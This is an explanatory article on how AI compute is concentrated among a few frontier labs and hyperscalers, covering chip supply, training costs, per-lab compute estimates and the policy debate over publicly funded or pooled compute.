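# The concentration of AI compute in a few closed labs, and the case for public or open compute

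## What compute is and why frontier AI needs so much of it

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Training a leading model takes so much compute that only a few companies, called frontier labs, now do it. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three keep their strongest models closed, so outsiders can use them only through a company's service, if at all. Some governments and universities want to fund or share compute so that others can do this work too. Critics answer that having few developers is safer, or that the labs already face enough competition.

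### What AI chips do

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To process text, a computer multiplies and adds these numbers an enormous number of times. Most of these operations do not depend on one another, so they can run at the same time, and AI chips are processors that do this parallel arithmetic very fast. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, which descend from graphics chips), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

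Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, sold for about $34,000, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute whose estimates make up a large part of the public data on compute. The H100 cost six times as much as Nvidia's best chip of 2016, but it performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Supply is tight because several steps in production depend on one or a few companies. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms make most of the fast memory they use, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for etching chips.

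Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. In real use, chips fall well short of their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data.

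### Research, training and inference

Training turns random parameters into a working model. The software has the model predict the next token in a stretch of text, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, then repeats this over all the training text. A token is a word or a piece of one, and three English words make about four tokens. Our World in Data puts the training text of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at 4 billion tokens, and that of GPT-4, from 2023, at almost 13 trillion. Further training then shapes the model's behaviour, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards good attempts.

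Running a finished model for users, called inference, also takes compute. Research compute goes to everything before the final training run: small-scale experiments, artificial training data, and models that the company never releases. The cost given in news reports is usually that of the final run alone, which leaves out most of the spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, of which final runs took roughly 10%. They also found low shares at two much smaller Chinese developers that had published their accounts, about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax.

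The compute needed for inference grows with the number of users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used more of its compute for research and development than for inference in 2024, then split it about evenly between the two in 2025. A lab with a popular product therefore has to divide its chips between its customers and its researchers.

### How much computation a training run takes

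A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run for a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. This estimate assumes the model uses all its parameters on every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of them at a time, and for those models only the active parameters count.

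GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, is the standard worked example. It has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ operations

Converting this into chip time requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak it reaches in practice. An H100 peaks at about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for this stage of training on the H800, a variant with the same peak speed but slower memory and links. At 35%, one chip performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so training GPT-3 would take about 253,000 H100-hours. That is 29 years on a single H100, or eleven days on a thousand. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu use, the rental would cost between $380,000 and $760,000. OpenAI had only older and slower chips in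 2020 and would have paid more.

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, released in July 2025 by Elon Musk's company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, around 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. A separate Epoch AI analysis estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. That is over three months of continuous work on 100,000 H100s. Both estimates rely on vague statements from xAI, and they are only loosely consistent. Together they imply that the chips ran at 57% of their 16-bit peak, far above Denain and Wu's range. The gap could be explained if xAI did part of the work in faster, less precise arithmetic.

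Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts training costs from Epoch AI's database. As of July 2026, the most expensive run in the database still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. Labs publish little about their newer runs, so the models of 2026 may well have cost more.

### How rising cost concentrates development

Labs spend such sums because larger training runs have tended to produce better models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) examines how much of the leading developers' advantage comes from private know-how and how much from scale. At the frontier, training compute explains 80% to 90% of the differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Know-how also matters. Company-specific effects explain 14% to 18% of the differences across all models, and among smaller models some developers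 get the same result with as little as one sixty-first of the compute that others need. But compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold in the paper's data, far more than the efficiency gain from any technique in the sample.

The relation is looser for any single model. OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

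The chips in a large training run also have to be close together. The software splits the work among thousands of them, and they must keep exchanging results before they can go on to the next step. Slow links leave expensive chips idle, so developers put them in one building or campus and connect them with special networks. A developer could in theory use fewer chips and train for longer, but runs cannot lengthen forever. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, uses Epoch AI figures that attribute about a third of the growth in training compute to longer runs, 40% to more chips and 27% to better ones. If runs stop lengthening, overall compute growth could slow after 2027, according to Epoch AI, though developers could respond by using more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several. Any project to pool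 scattered machines would also have to spread its runs in this way.

Before a training run of this size can begin, someone has to have paid for the chips and the data centre, which cost far more than the run itself. The $490 million for Grok 4 is in effect a rental charge for some months' use. At the H100's release price, 100,000 of the chips cost $3.4 billion, not including the building, network or power supply. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

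Training frontier AI models is becoming more expensive even though computation is getting cheaper. Performance per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, but the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold every year since 2020. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016. For models such as GPT-4, chips and staff were the largest expenses, at tens of millions of dollars each, while energy made up only 2% to 6% of the total. The paper projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. Total budgets already far exceed that figure. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the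 third quarter of 2026 alone.

### The partnerships between labs and cloud companies

Few organisations could supply compute on this scale, and most of those that could were hyperscalers, the companies that own very large numbers of data centres: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, so that lab had a wealthy owner from early on. OpenAI and Anthropic were independent and made deals with cloud companies. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google invested too. The labs got access to chips they could not have bought, and the cloud companies got stakes in the labs and very large customers. Part of each investment came back to the cloud company as payment for computing.

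These ties have since multiplied and become less exclusive. OpenAI added Oracle and the specialist cloud firm CoreWeave as suppliers, then Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. OpenAI used to receive 20% of Microsoft's revenue from selling access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers, but it has received none since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic expanded its contracts with Amazon and Google in the same month. As part of its deal, Amazon committed to invest another $25 billion in equity, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor xAI. The rent, which also covers part of a second site, is up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

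Suppliers now help the labs finance their hardware as well as providing it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Outside investors committed $34.5 billion in debt to buy Google's TPUs, which Anthropic leases. Broadcom, which helps to produce those chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest portion with Broadcom's backing pays 5.75% interest, and the portion without it pays 8.5%. The backed lenders are also repaid first, which accounts for some of the gap, so the gap overstates the value of Broadcom's backing. Still, a newcomer without such a supplier's backing would have to borrow on worse terms, if it could borrow at all.

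### How revenue buys more compute

Better models bring in revenue, and that revenue, along with the investment it attracts, pays for the compute for the next models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes this loop and puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. The two firms book cloud sales differently, which makes Anthropic's figure look higher relative to OpenAI's, but this hardly affects the upward trend.

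Anthropic's filing for its share sale in October 2026 shows the loop in one company's accounts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, points out that the company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025; by the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents. In that quarter it had $11.6 billion of revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The remaining revenue helps pay for the next round of compute, for which Tully adds up $630 billion in infrastructure commitments and Parekh counts about $800 billion. By Tully's count, Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion, so it would still owe that money if revenue fell short.

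If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a follower that learns the answer from publications, rumours or the leader's own outputs can skip much of the search. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore put a larger share of their spending into final runs, and checked how companies divide theirs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question. Copying also leaves a follower behind the leader, and to get ahead it would have to pay for its own search.

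### Kinds of openness and kinds of shared compute

What outsiders can do with a model depends on what its developer releases. They can send requests to a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and read its answers, but the developer can change or withdraw it. Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, such as those from China's DeepSeek, and run and modify it on their own machines. If the developer keeps the training data and code private, though, nobody else can check how the model was made or repeat the process. Fully open models, such as the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, come with their parameters, training data and code. Users of either kind of open model avoid the cost of training, but they still need compute to run it, and repeating the training of a fully open model costs about as much as the original training.

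Public compute is compute that a government owns, funds or buys, and allocates for purposes it has chosen. One example is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States, which provides researchers with compute, data and models. Pooled compute comes from several universities, firms or volunteers who contribute machines or money to a shared project and publish the results. The two overlap when a government joins a pool, but a pool need not involve a government, and a government can give public compute to a company that keeps its model closed.

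Four camps disagree about what to do about the concentration of compute. The first wants governments to pay for compute so that research and public services do not depend on a few firms. The second wants researchers and companies to pool their resources to build fully open models. The third holds that the most powerful systems are safer in few hands, where governments can watch them more easily. The fourth thinks that competition, much of it from open-weight models, already limits what the labs can do with their lead.

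## Who owns and who uses the world's AI compute

The company that owns an AI chip is often not the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they run on. Google and Meta own very large numbers of chips, but their AI labs get only part of them. The pattern of concentration therefore depends on whether one counts owners or users.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers, counting Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips (H100e), a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from its own TPUs. Its Nvidia chips provided about 1.2 million H100e, less than Meta's 1.8 million. All Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the world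 total, less than any of the largest American owners.

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so these figures come from sales. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers make up about half of its data centre revenue. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For 2025, it attributes 21% of Nvidia's data centre revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, about 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle. It assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. The TPU assignment will have to change for 2026, because Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic.

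Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* are wide, spanning a factor of about two, and the totals include chips that buyers have received but not yet installed. In March 2026 the institute cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon published its own figures, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. This lowered the world total by roughly 700,000 H100e, or about 4%. Errors of that size could change the hyperscalers' share by a few percentage points, but these companies would still own most of the world's compute.

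Epoch AI counts chips as belonging to the technology company that controls them, even when outside investors own part of the data centre through a joint venture or lenders hold it as collateral. It sorts the hyperscalers' use of their chips into three kinds: renting them to other companies, supplying their own AI labs, and running products such as advertising and search. It does not know which use takes the most chips. Meta has had no cloud business, so it has kept its chips for itself. Cloud contracts with labs typically last about five years, during which a hyperscaler cannot easily take the chips back for its own lab.

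The ownership estimates stop at the end of 2025, and later evidence is mixed on whether the hyperscalers' share is rising or falling. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's sales grew fastest among its smaller customers, which would lower the hyperscalers' share. But the supply of Google's chips has risen very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of Google's TPU fleet nine months earlier. Some of the new chips may belong to other companies, though.

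### How much the leading labs use

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute available to five labs at the end of 2025. The estimates cover research, training and inference, and include chips that a lab has rented but left idle. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI.

| Lab | Median, million H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
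| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Chips in the Colossus data centres |

OpenAI's figure has the firmest basis. The company said that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this power into chips by assuming that OpenAI added the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling shortly before, then dividing the added power by what each type draws in its server. This gives about 890 H100e per megawatt. A second method divides the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 by rental prices. It gives 1.64 million H100e, very close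 to the power-based estimate. The methods disagree more for the end of 2024, with 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method.

Anthropic has not disclosed its capacity. The estimate starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. About half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less computation per watt than the Nvidia and Google chips that it also rents:

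1,377 megawatts × 865 H100e per megawatt ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The memo puts Anthropic's power at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper. Amazon also built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic that held about 470,000 H100e by the end of 2025, so a total near a million is plausible for Anthropic.

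For Google DeepMind and Meta's lab the difficulty is dividing up the parent company's chips. Google owned 4.98 million H100e, of which perhaps 69% was installed and running. Google says that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. The model gives DeepMind 35% of that half, for business customers who use its Gemini models, and 57% of the other half:

4.98 million × 0.69 × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.58 million H100e

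The 35% and the 57% are largely guesses, and DeepMind's true share of Google's compute could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Meta's split is also uncertain, because its systems for choosing posts and advertisements need many AI chips too. The estimate assigns the lab about half of the running total, a split that Epoch AI's documentation calls "pretty rough". SpaceXAI's chips are easier to count because most of them sat in two well-documented data centres. The documentation lists 635,000 H100e for the lab rather than 615,000, to allow for a one-in-three chance that part of an extension was already running.

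The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most compute. Anthropic almost certainly had much less than OpenAI. OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and including them could raise the figure by up to a quarter. Anthropic's figure includes the equivalent chips at its cloud partners, because Anthropic pays for them.

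The order may well have changed during 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in its Colossus data centres, but it was renting at least a fifth of that to Anthropic and had agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google starting in October.

### The labs' share of the world's compute

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Not all of these were running, because delivered chips can spend weeks or months in storage, assembly or installation. If that delay is one quarter, about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025, and if it is two quarters, about 12 million were. Epoch AI uses both assumptions because data on the delay are scarce. The cloud firm CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in early 2025 and had cut it to weeks by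 the end of the year.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e:

6.1 ÷ 16 ≈ 38%

6.1 ÷ 12 ≈ 51%

The higher figure is a little too high because a longer delay would also mean fewer running chips at Google and Meta, and so fewer for their labs. If the two-quarter delay is applied to Google and Meta as well, the five labs have about 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of 12 million. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had between 18% and 24%.

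At least half of the world's running AI compute was therefore probably outside these five labs. Google and Meta used some of it for recommendation systems. Smaller developers used some, as did companies running open-weight models or making systems for video, biology and robotics. No reliable breakdown exists. Little of this compute was unused and available to a public or academic project. The hyperscalers owned most of the total, so such a project would often have to rent from the companies that supply the labs or buy chips from the same designers.

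### Whether two labs could come to use most of it

OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. In May 2026 Epoch AI illustrated where this could lead. Suppose the two labs together use 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they have every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

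The share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches 84% after five. It would pass 100% some months later, so at least one of the growth rates has to change before then.

Small changes to those rates greatly change how fast the labs' share grows. According to Epoch AI, the world total recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, which is slower than the illustration assumes. If the labs still quadrupled their compute each year, their share would double in about 20 months and reach 100% in under four years. But the fourfold figure is also uncertain, since it relies on OpenAI's statements about power. The estimate from cloud spending suggests that OpenAI's compute grew only 3.2-fold in 2025, when the world total tripled. At those rates, the labs' share would take about a decade to double.

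Spending in 2026 suggests that the labs are still gaining. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though part of the increase reflects higher prices. Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month to use 110,000 chips, which are probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. The price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times what large customers paid on long contracts in August 2025. The deal may include costs that ordinary contracts do not, but it suggests that renting compute is becoming more expensive.

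A lack of money could end the trend before the labs run out of chips to rent. Once the labs use most of the world's compute, their share can grow only as fast as the total does. Quadrupling every year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. The hyperscalers are already near the limit of what they can fund from their own income. In June 2026, their capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Beyond that point, they must borrow, draw on savings or find outside investors.

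The labs' revenue would also have to keep up. OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in the year to August 2026, but You and Bye point out that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year. Customers could move to other developers, because the leading models change often. If Google, Meta and SpaceXAI grew just as fast, the two leaders would have less compute, though frontier labs as a group would use up the rest sooner.

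Strong demand tends to concentrate compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an analysis in which the number of tokens the world can produce grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. In such a shortage, chips go to the highest bidders, and the labs with the fastest-growing revenue are well placed to outbid universities and smaller firms.

### The companies that make the chips

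The hyperscalers depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designed the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. A factory, usually one of TSMC's, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers using lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The best of these machines come from ASML. The finished wafer is cut into small pieces called dies, and a process called advanced packaging joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) so that data can pass between them quickly.

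Packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the production of AI chips in 2025, while the supply of processor dies did not, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Ordering more dies would therefore not have produced many more finished chips. Unless production grows, a government that pays for a new data centre will draw its chips from the same limited supply as the hyperscalers.

Designing its own chips gives Google a cost advantage over labs that rent theirs. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than Nvidia's GB200, which has a similar peak speed. Google DeepMind also avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind may pay under $1 per H100-equivalent hour, less than half the cost of renting Nvidia chips from a cloud company. A public project that rented Nvidia chips would therefore get much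 less compute than Google for the same budget.

These earlier stages are more concentrated than the labs are. Five labs used up to half of the world's compute, but fabrication depends almost entirely on TSMC. Adding a sixth or seventh lab, public or private, would not reduce that dependence.

### Where the compute is

Most AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* (October 2026) uses customs records to estimate that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which looked only at large clusters, put the United States at about 75% and China at 15%. It also found that governments and universities held a shrinking share.

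American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, so they own part of the 18%. The five hyperscalers and Chinese companies together own about 76% of the world's AI compute. American firms such as SpaceX and CoreWeave own some of the other 24%, but nobody has published a full breakdown. European, Asian and Middle Eastern owners probably hold only a small share, but the data do not show how small.

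China's share is also uncertain. The ownership figure of just over 5% leaves out smuggled chips. Researchers Grunewald and Fist, cited by Epoch AI, estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. It would take millions to bring China close to the American hyperscalers. Epoch AI also notes that US export rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent compute in other countries. Neither the ownership nor the customs figures count that compute as China's.

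Huawei is now the largest source of AI compute in China, at least on paper. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (81,000 H100e) and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger provides about 480 H100e per megawatt, half as much as a typical mix of Nvidia and Google chips, so China would need roughly twice as much electricity for the same peak speed.

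The main obstacle for Huawei is making enough chips. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, and it gets nearly three times as much computation out of each gigabyte. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories produce more, but the gap in computation per gigabyte to widen to nine times. Together, these gaps put Huawei's computing output at about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028. Huawei cannot easily catch up by making better chips, because it is limited to older manufacturing processes. It plans to stack circuits on top of one another, but the first AI chip made this way is not due until 2030.

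Imports could increase China's compute much faster than domestic production could. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping US export controls, considers what would happen if the United States let Nvidia sell China three million H200 chips in 2026. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this would add 3 million H100e to the roughly 1 million that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. The article estimates that China could not produce that much itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China's access to compute over the next few years therefore depends heavily on US export policy.

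Chinese labs also have less money to spend on chips. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. In a model described in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as the US economy to chip supply disruptions, including one in Taiwan.

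## The case for publicly funded compute

Governments and universities hold a shrinking share of the world's large AI clusters, so they increasingly rely on private companies for advanced AI. Advocates of "public AI" want governments to build their own capacity. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, 2024) gives the most detailed version of the argument. Sitaraman is a law professor who directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which published the paper. Pascal worked at the White House for seven years.

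Under the paper's proposal, the government would own and run some layers of the AI supply chain, such as data centres and models, alongside private ones. It would also regulate the companies in those layers as American law has long regulated railways and power companies. The paper is partly an answer to industry leaders such as Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who has said that breaking up American technology companies would let Chinese ones dominate.

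Sitaraman and Pascal do not address whether models should be open, which is where Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) begin in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*. Open-source software spread because anyone with an ordinary computer could run and change it. Large AI models also need GPUs, engineers and a steady budget. The paper compares them to a library whose books are free, but which is so big that readers have to hire a private guide to find one. Tan and colleagues therefore want public funding for running and updating open models as well as training them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), also distinguishes an open licence from real access and recommends a strategy for public-interest compute.

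### Dependence on a few suppliers

A company that is a government's only supplier of an essential service can raise its price, demand concessions or refuse to supply. Sitaraman and Pascal use Starlink, the satellite internet service that Elon Musk controls, as their main example. Musk acknowledged in 2023 that he had withheld the service to prevent a Ukrainian attack, and they ask whether one person should be able to undercut US policy in a war. Technical failures also spread further when many organisations use the same supplier, as in the outage that the security firm CrowdStrike caused in 2024.

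In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who moved from government supercomputing to the AI infrastructure business, replied to the paper point by point soon after it appeared. He doubted that a successful technology company would ever withhold a product over a political disagreement, and asked for an example. He reasoned that the company and the damage to its reputation would both outlast the president.

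A partial example came in 2026, when Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The dispute showed that a supplier's policy could conflict with the government's, although Anthropic had asked for limits on use, which is less drastic than switching off a service during a battle. A commentary in Fortune (2026) concluded that the United States should not outsource military AI any more than it should outsource the design of its weapons, and listed government-led model development among the remedies.

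For most other countries, the suppliers are also foreign, and mainly American. The dependence argument is therefore stronger for Canada or Japan than for the United States, which can at least regulate its suppliers. Taylor and Tan argue in *Public AI is the new multilateralism* that middle powers should share public AI infrastructure as their best chance of keeping pace with the United States and China.

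### Research that companies neglect

Companies invest where they can charge for the result. Sitaraman and Pascal contrast the billions of dollars technology firms have spent on choosing which videos and advertisements to show with the much smaller effort to improve veterans' benefits. They expect the same pattern in AI, with too little work on poverty, disease and AI safety. Schneier's *On the Need for an AI Public Option* compares public AI research to the energy and medical research that the US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health fund inside government.

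Tan and colleagues point to GPT-SW3, a model that Swedish researchers trained because ChatGPT performed poorly in Swedish and other Scandinavian languages. They also describe CLAP, a model linking language and sound that the nonprofit LAION built with help from public supercomputers. Users downloaded CLAP 14 million times a month in January 2026, compared with 6 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-8B and 170,000 for one of the fully open OLMo models. These figures show that a project on public machines can produce something many people use, though downloads are a poor measure of the relative value of such different models, and one of the paper's authors works with LAION.

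Lockwood replies that companies already have an interest in solving such problems, because hungry and sick people buy less. This is his weakest objection, because a cure for a disease of the poor would help every company only a little, and no single company has much reason to pay for it.

He is more persuasive about cost. An application for veterans' benefits costs much less to build than the data centres and models it runs on, and an agency could build it on an existing model. He also observes that the US government's great technical successes, such as the moon landing, came in fields where there was no profit to be made. That counts against a government copy of ChatGPT, but it also supports public compute for scientific and social research that has no paying customers.

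### Prices

Sitaraman and Pascal expect a public alternative to lower what the government pays private suppliers, even if only public agencies can use it. If an agency can do the work itself, there is a limit to what a contractor can charge:

highest price = cost of doing the work in-house + cost of switching

If an agency has no alternative to a private AI service, the provider can charge up to what the service is worth to the agency. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier extends this idea to the public, arguing that a widely available public service would set a standard that private ones have to beat.

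Under the same formula, a public alternative puts no pressure on private providers if it costs the government more than they charge. For example, a public service running on rented Nvidia chips could not undercut Google, which has cheaper chips of its own. A government that bought its own machines would have a better chance of restraining cloud prices because it would avoid the cloud company's profit margin, though it would still pay Nvidia's.

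Lockwood adds that in the present shortage of compute, an AI company with more customers than it can serve has no need to win over a demanding government. He also disputes the comparison with defence contracts, which Sitaraman and Pascal use to argue that weak competition leads to delays and overruns. In his experience, supercomputers arrive late because nobody has built anything like them before, and a government team would run into the same difficulties. Public capacity could still help officials judge whether a bid is fair, though this requires expertise more than a large data centre.

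### A public say over a basic resource

Advocates of public AI think compute and models are becoming like roads, water and electricity, which are so important to daily life that most governments own or closely regulate them. Companies now decide which copyrighted works to train on, who gets access and when a service ends. Schneier wants the public to have a say in these choices.

Tan and colleagues answer the objection that cheap chatbots already give everyone access by pointing out that a company can easily withdraw it. Alibaba ended the free version of its Qwen Code service in April 2026, and Meta has reportedly moved from open-weight to closed models. Tan and colleagues want publicly accountable institutions, including governments, universities and nonprofits, to host and maintain models. They also want private companies to commit to openness, by law if necessary.

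Giving the public a say could also lead to less compute. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, shares the worry about concentrated power but doubts that large-scale AI deserves public support. In its 2025 road map, the institute argues that the promised economic growth is speculative, while the harm to communities near data centres is well documented. It calls for public-centred innovation "without AI at the center", and in a later guide to data-centre policy it urges the federal government to roll back subsidies. Kapur and Narayanan (2026) are less hostile in *On Building and Funding Public AI, Governments Must Be Tactical*, but they too warn governments against treating AI solely as infrastructure to build. Both positions are useful because the case for public AI tends to assume that more public compute is the best use of the money. Tan and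 colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking governments to redirect what they already spend on AI rather than take funds from elsewhere.

### Four designs

People use "public AI" for at least four policies, each with different purposes. A government can give researchers credits to spend with private cloud companies, buy its own machines, set up a public body to develop models, or regulate private companies as utilities.

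| Design | Dependence on suppliers | Neglected research | Prices | Public say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits | Unchanged | Helps, if funders choose such projects | Little effect | Over who gets credits |
| Publicly owned machines | Lower for cloud services, unchanged for chips | Helps | Offers an alternative to cloud rental | Over who uses the machines |
| Public model developer | Lower for models | Helps where existing models fall short | Offers an alternative to the labs' models | Over training data and model behaviour |
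| Utility-style regulation | Unchanged, but suppliers have less freedom to exploit it | Little effect | Can ban discriminatory pricing | Through rules for private companies |

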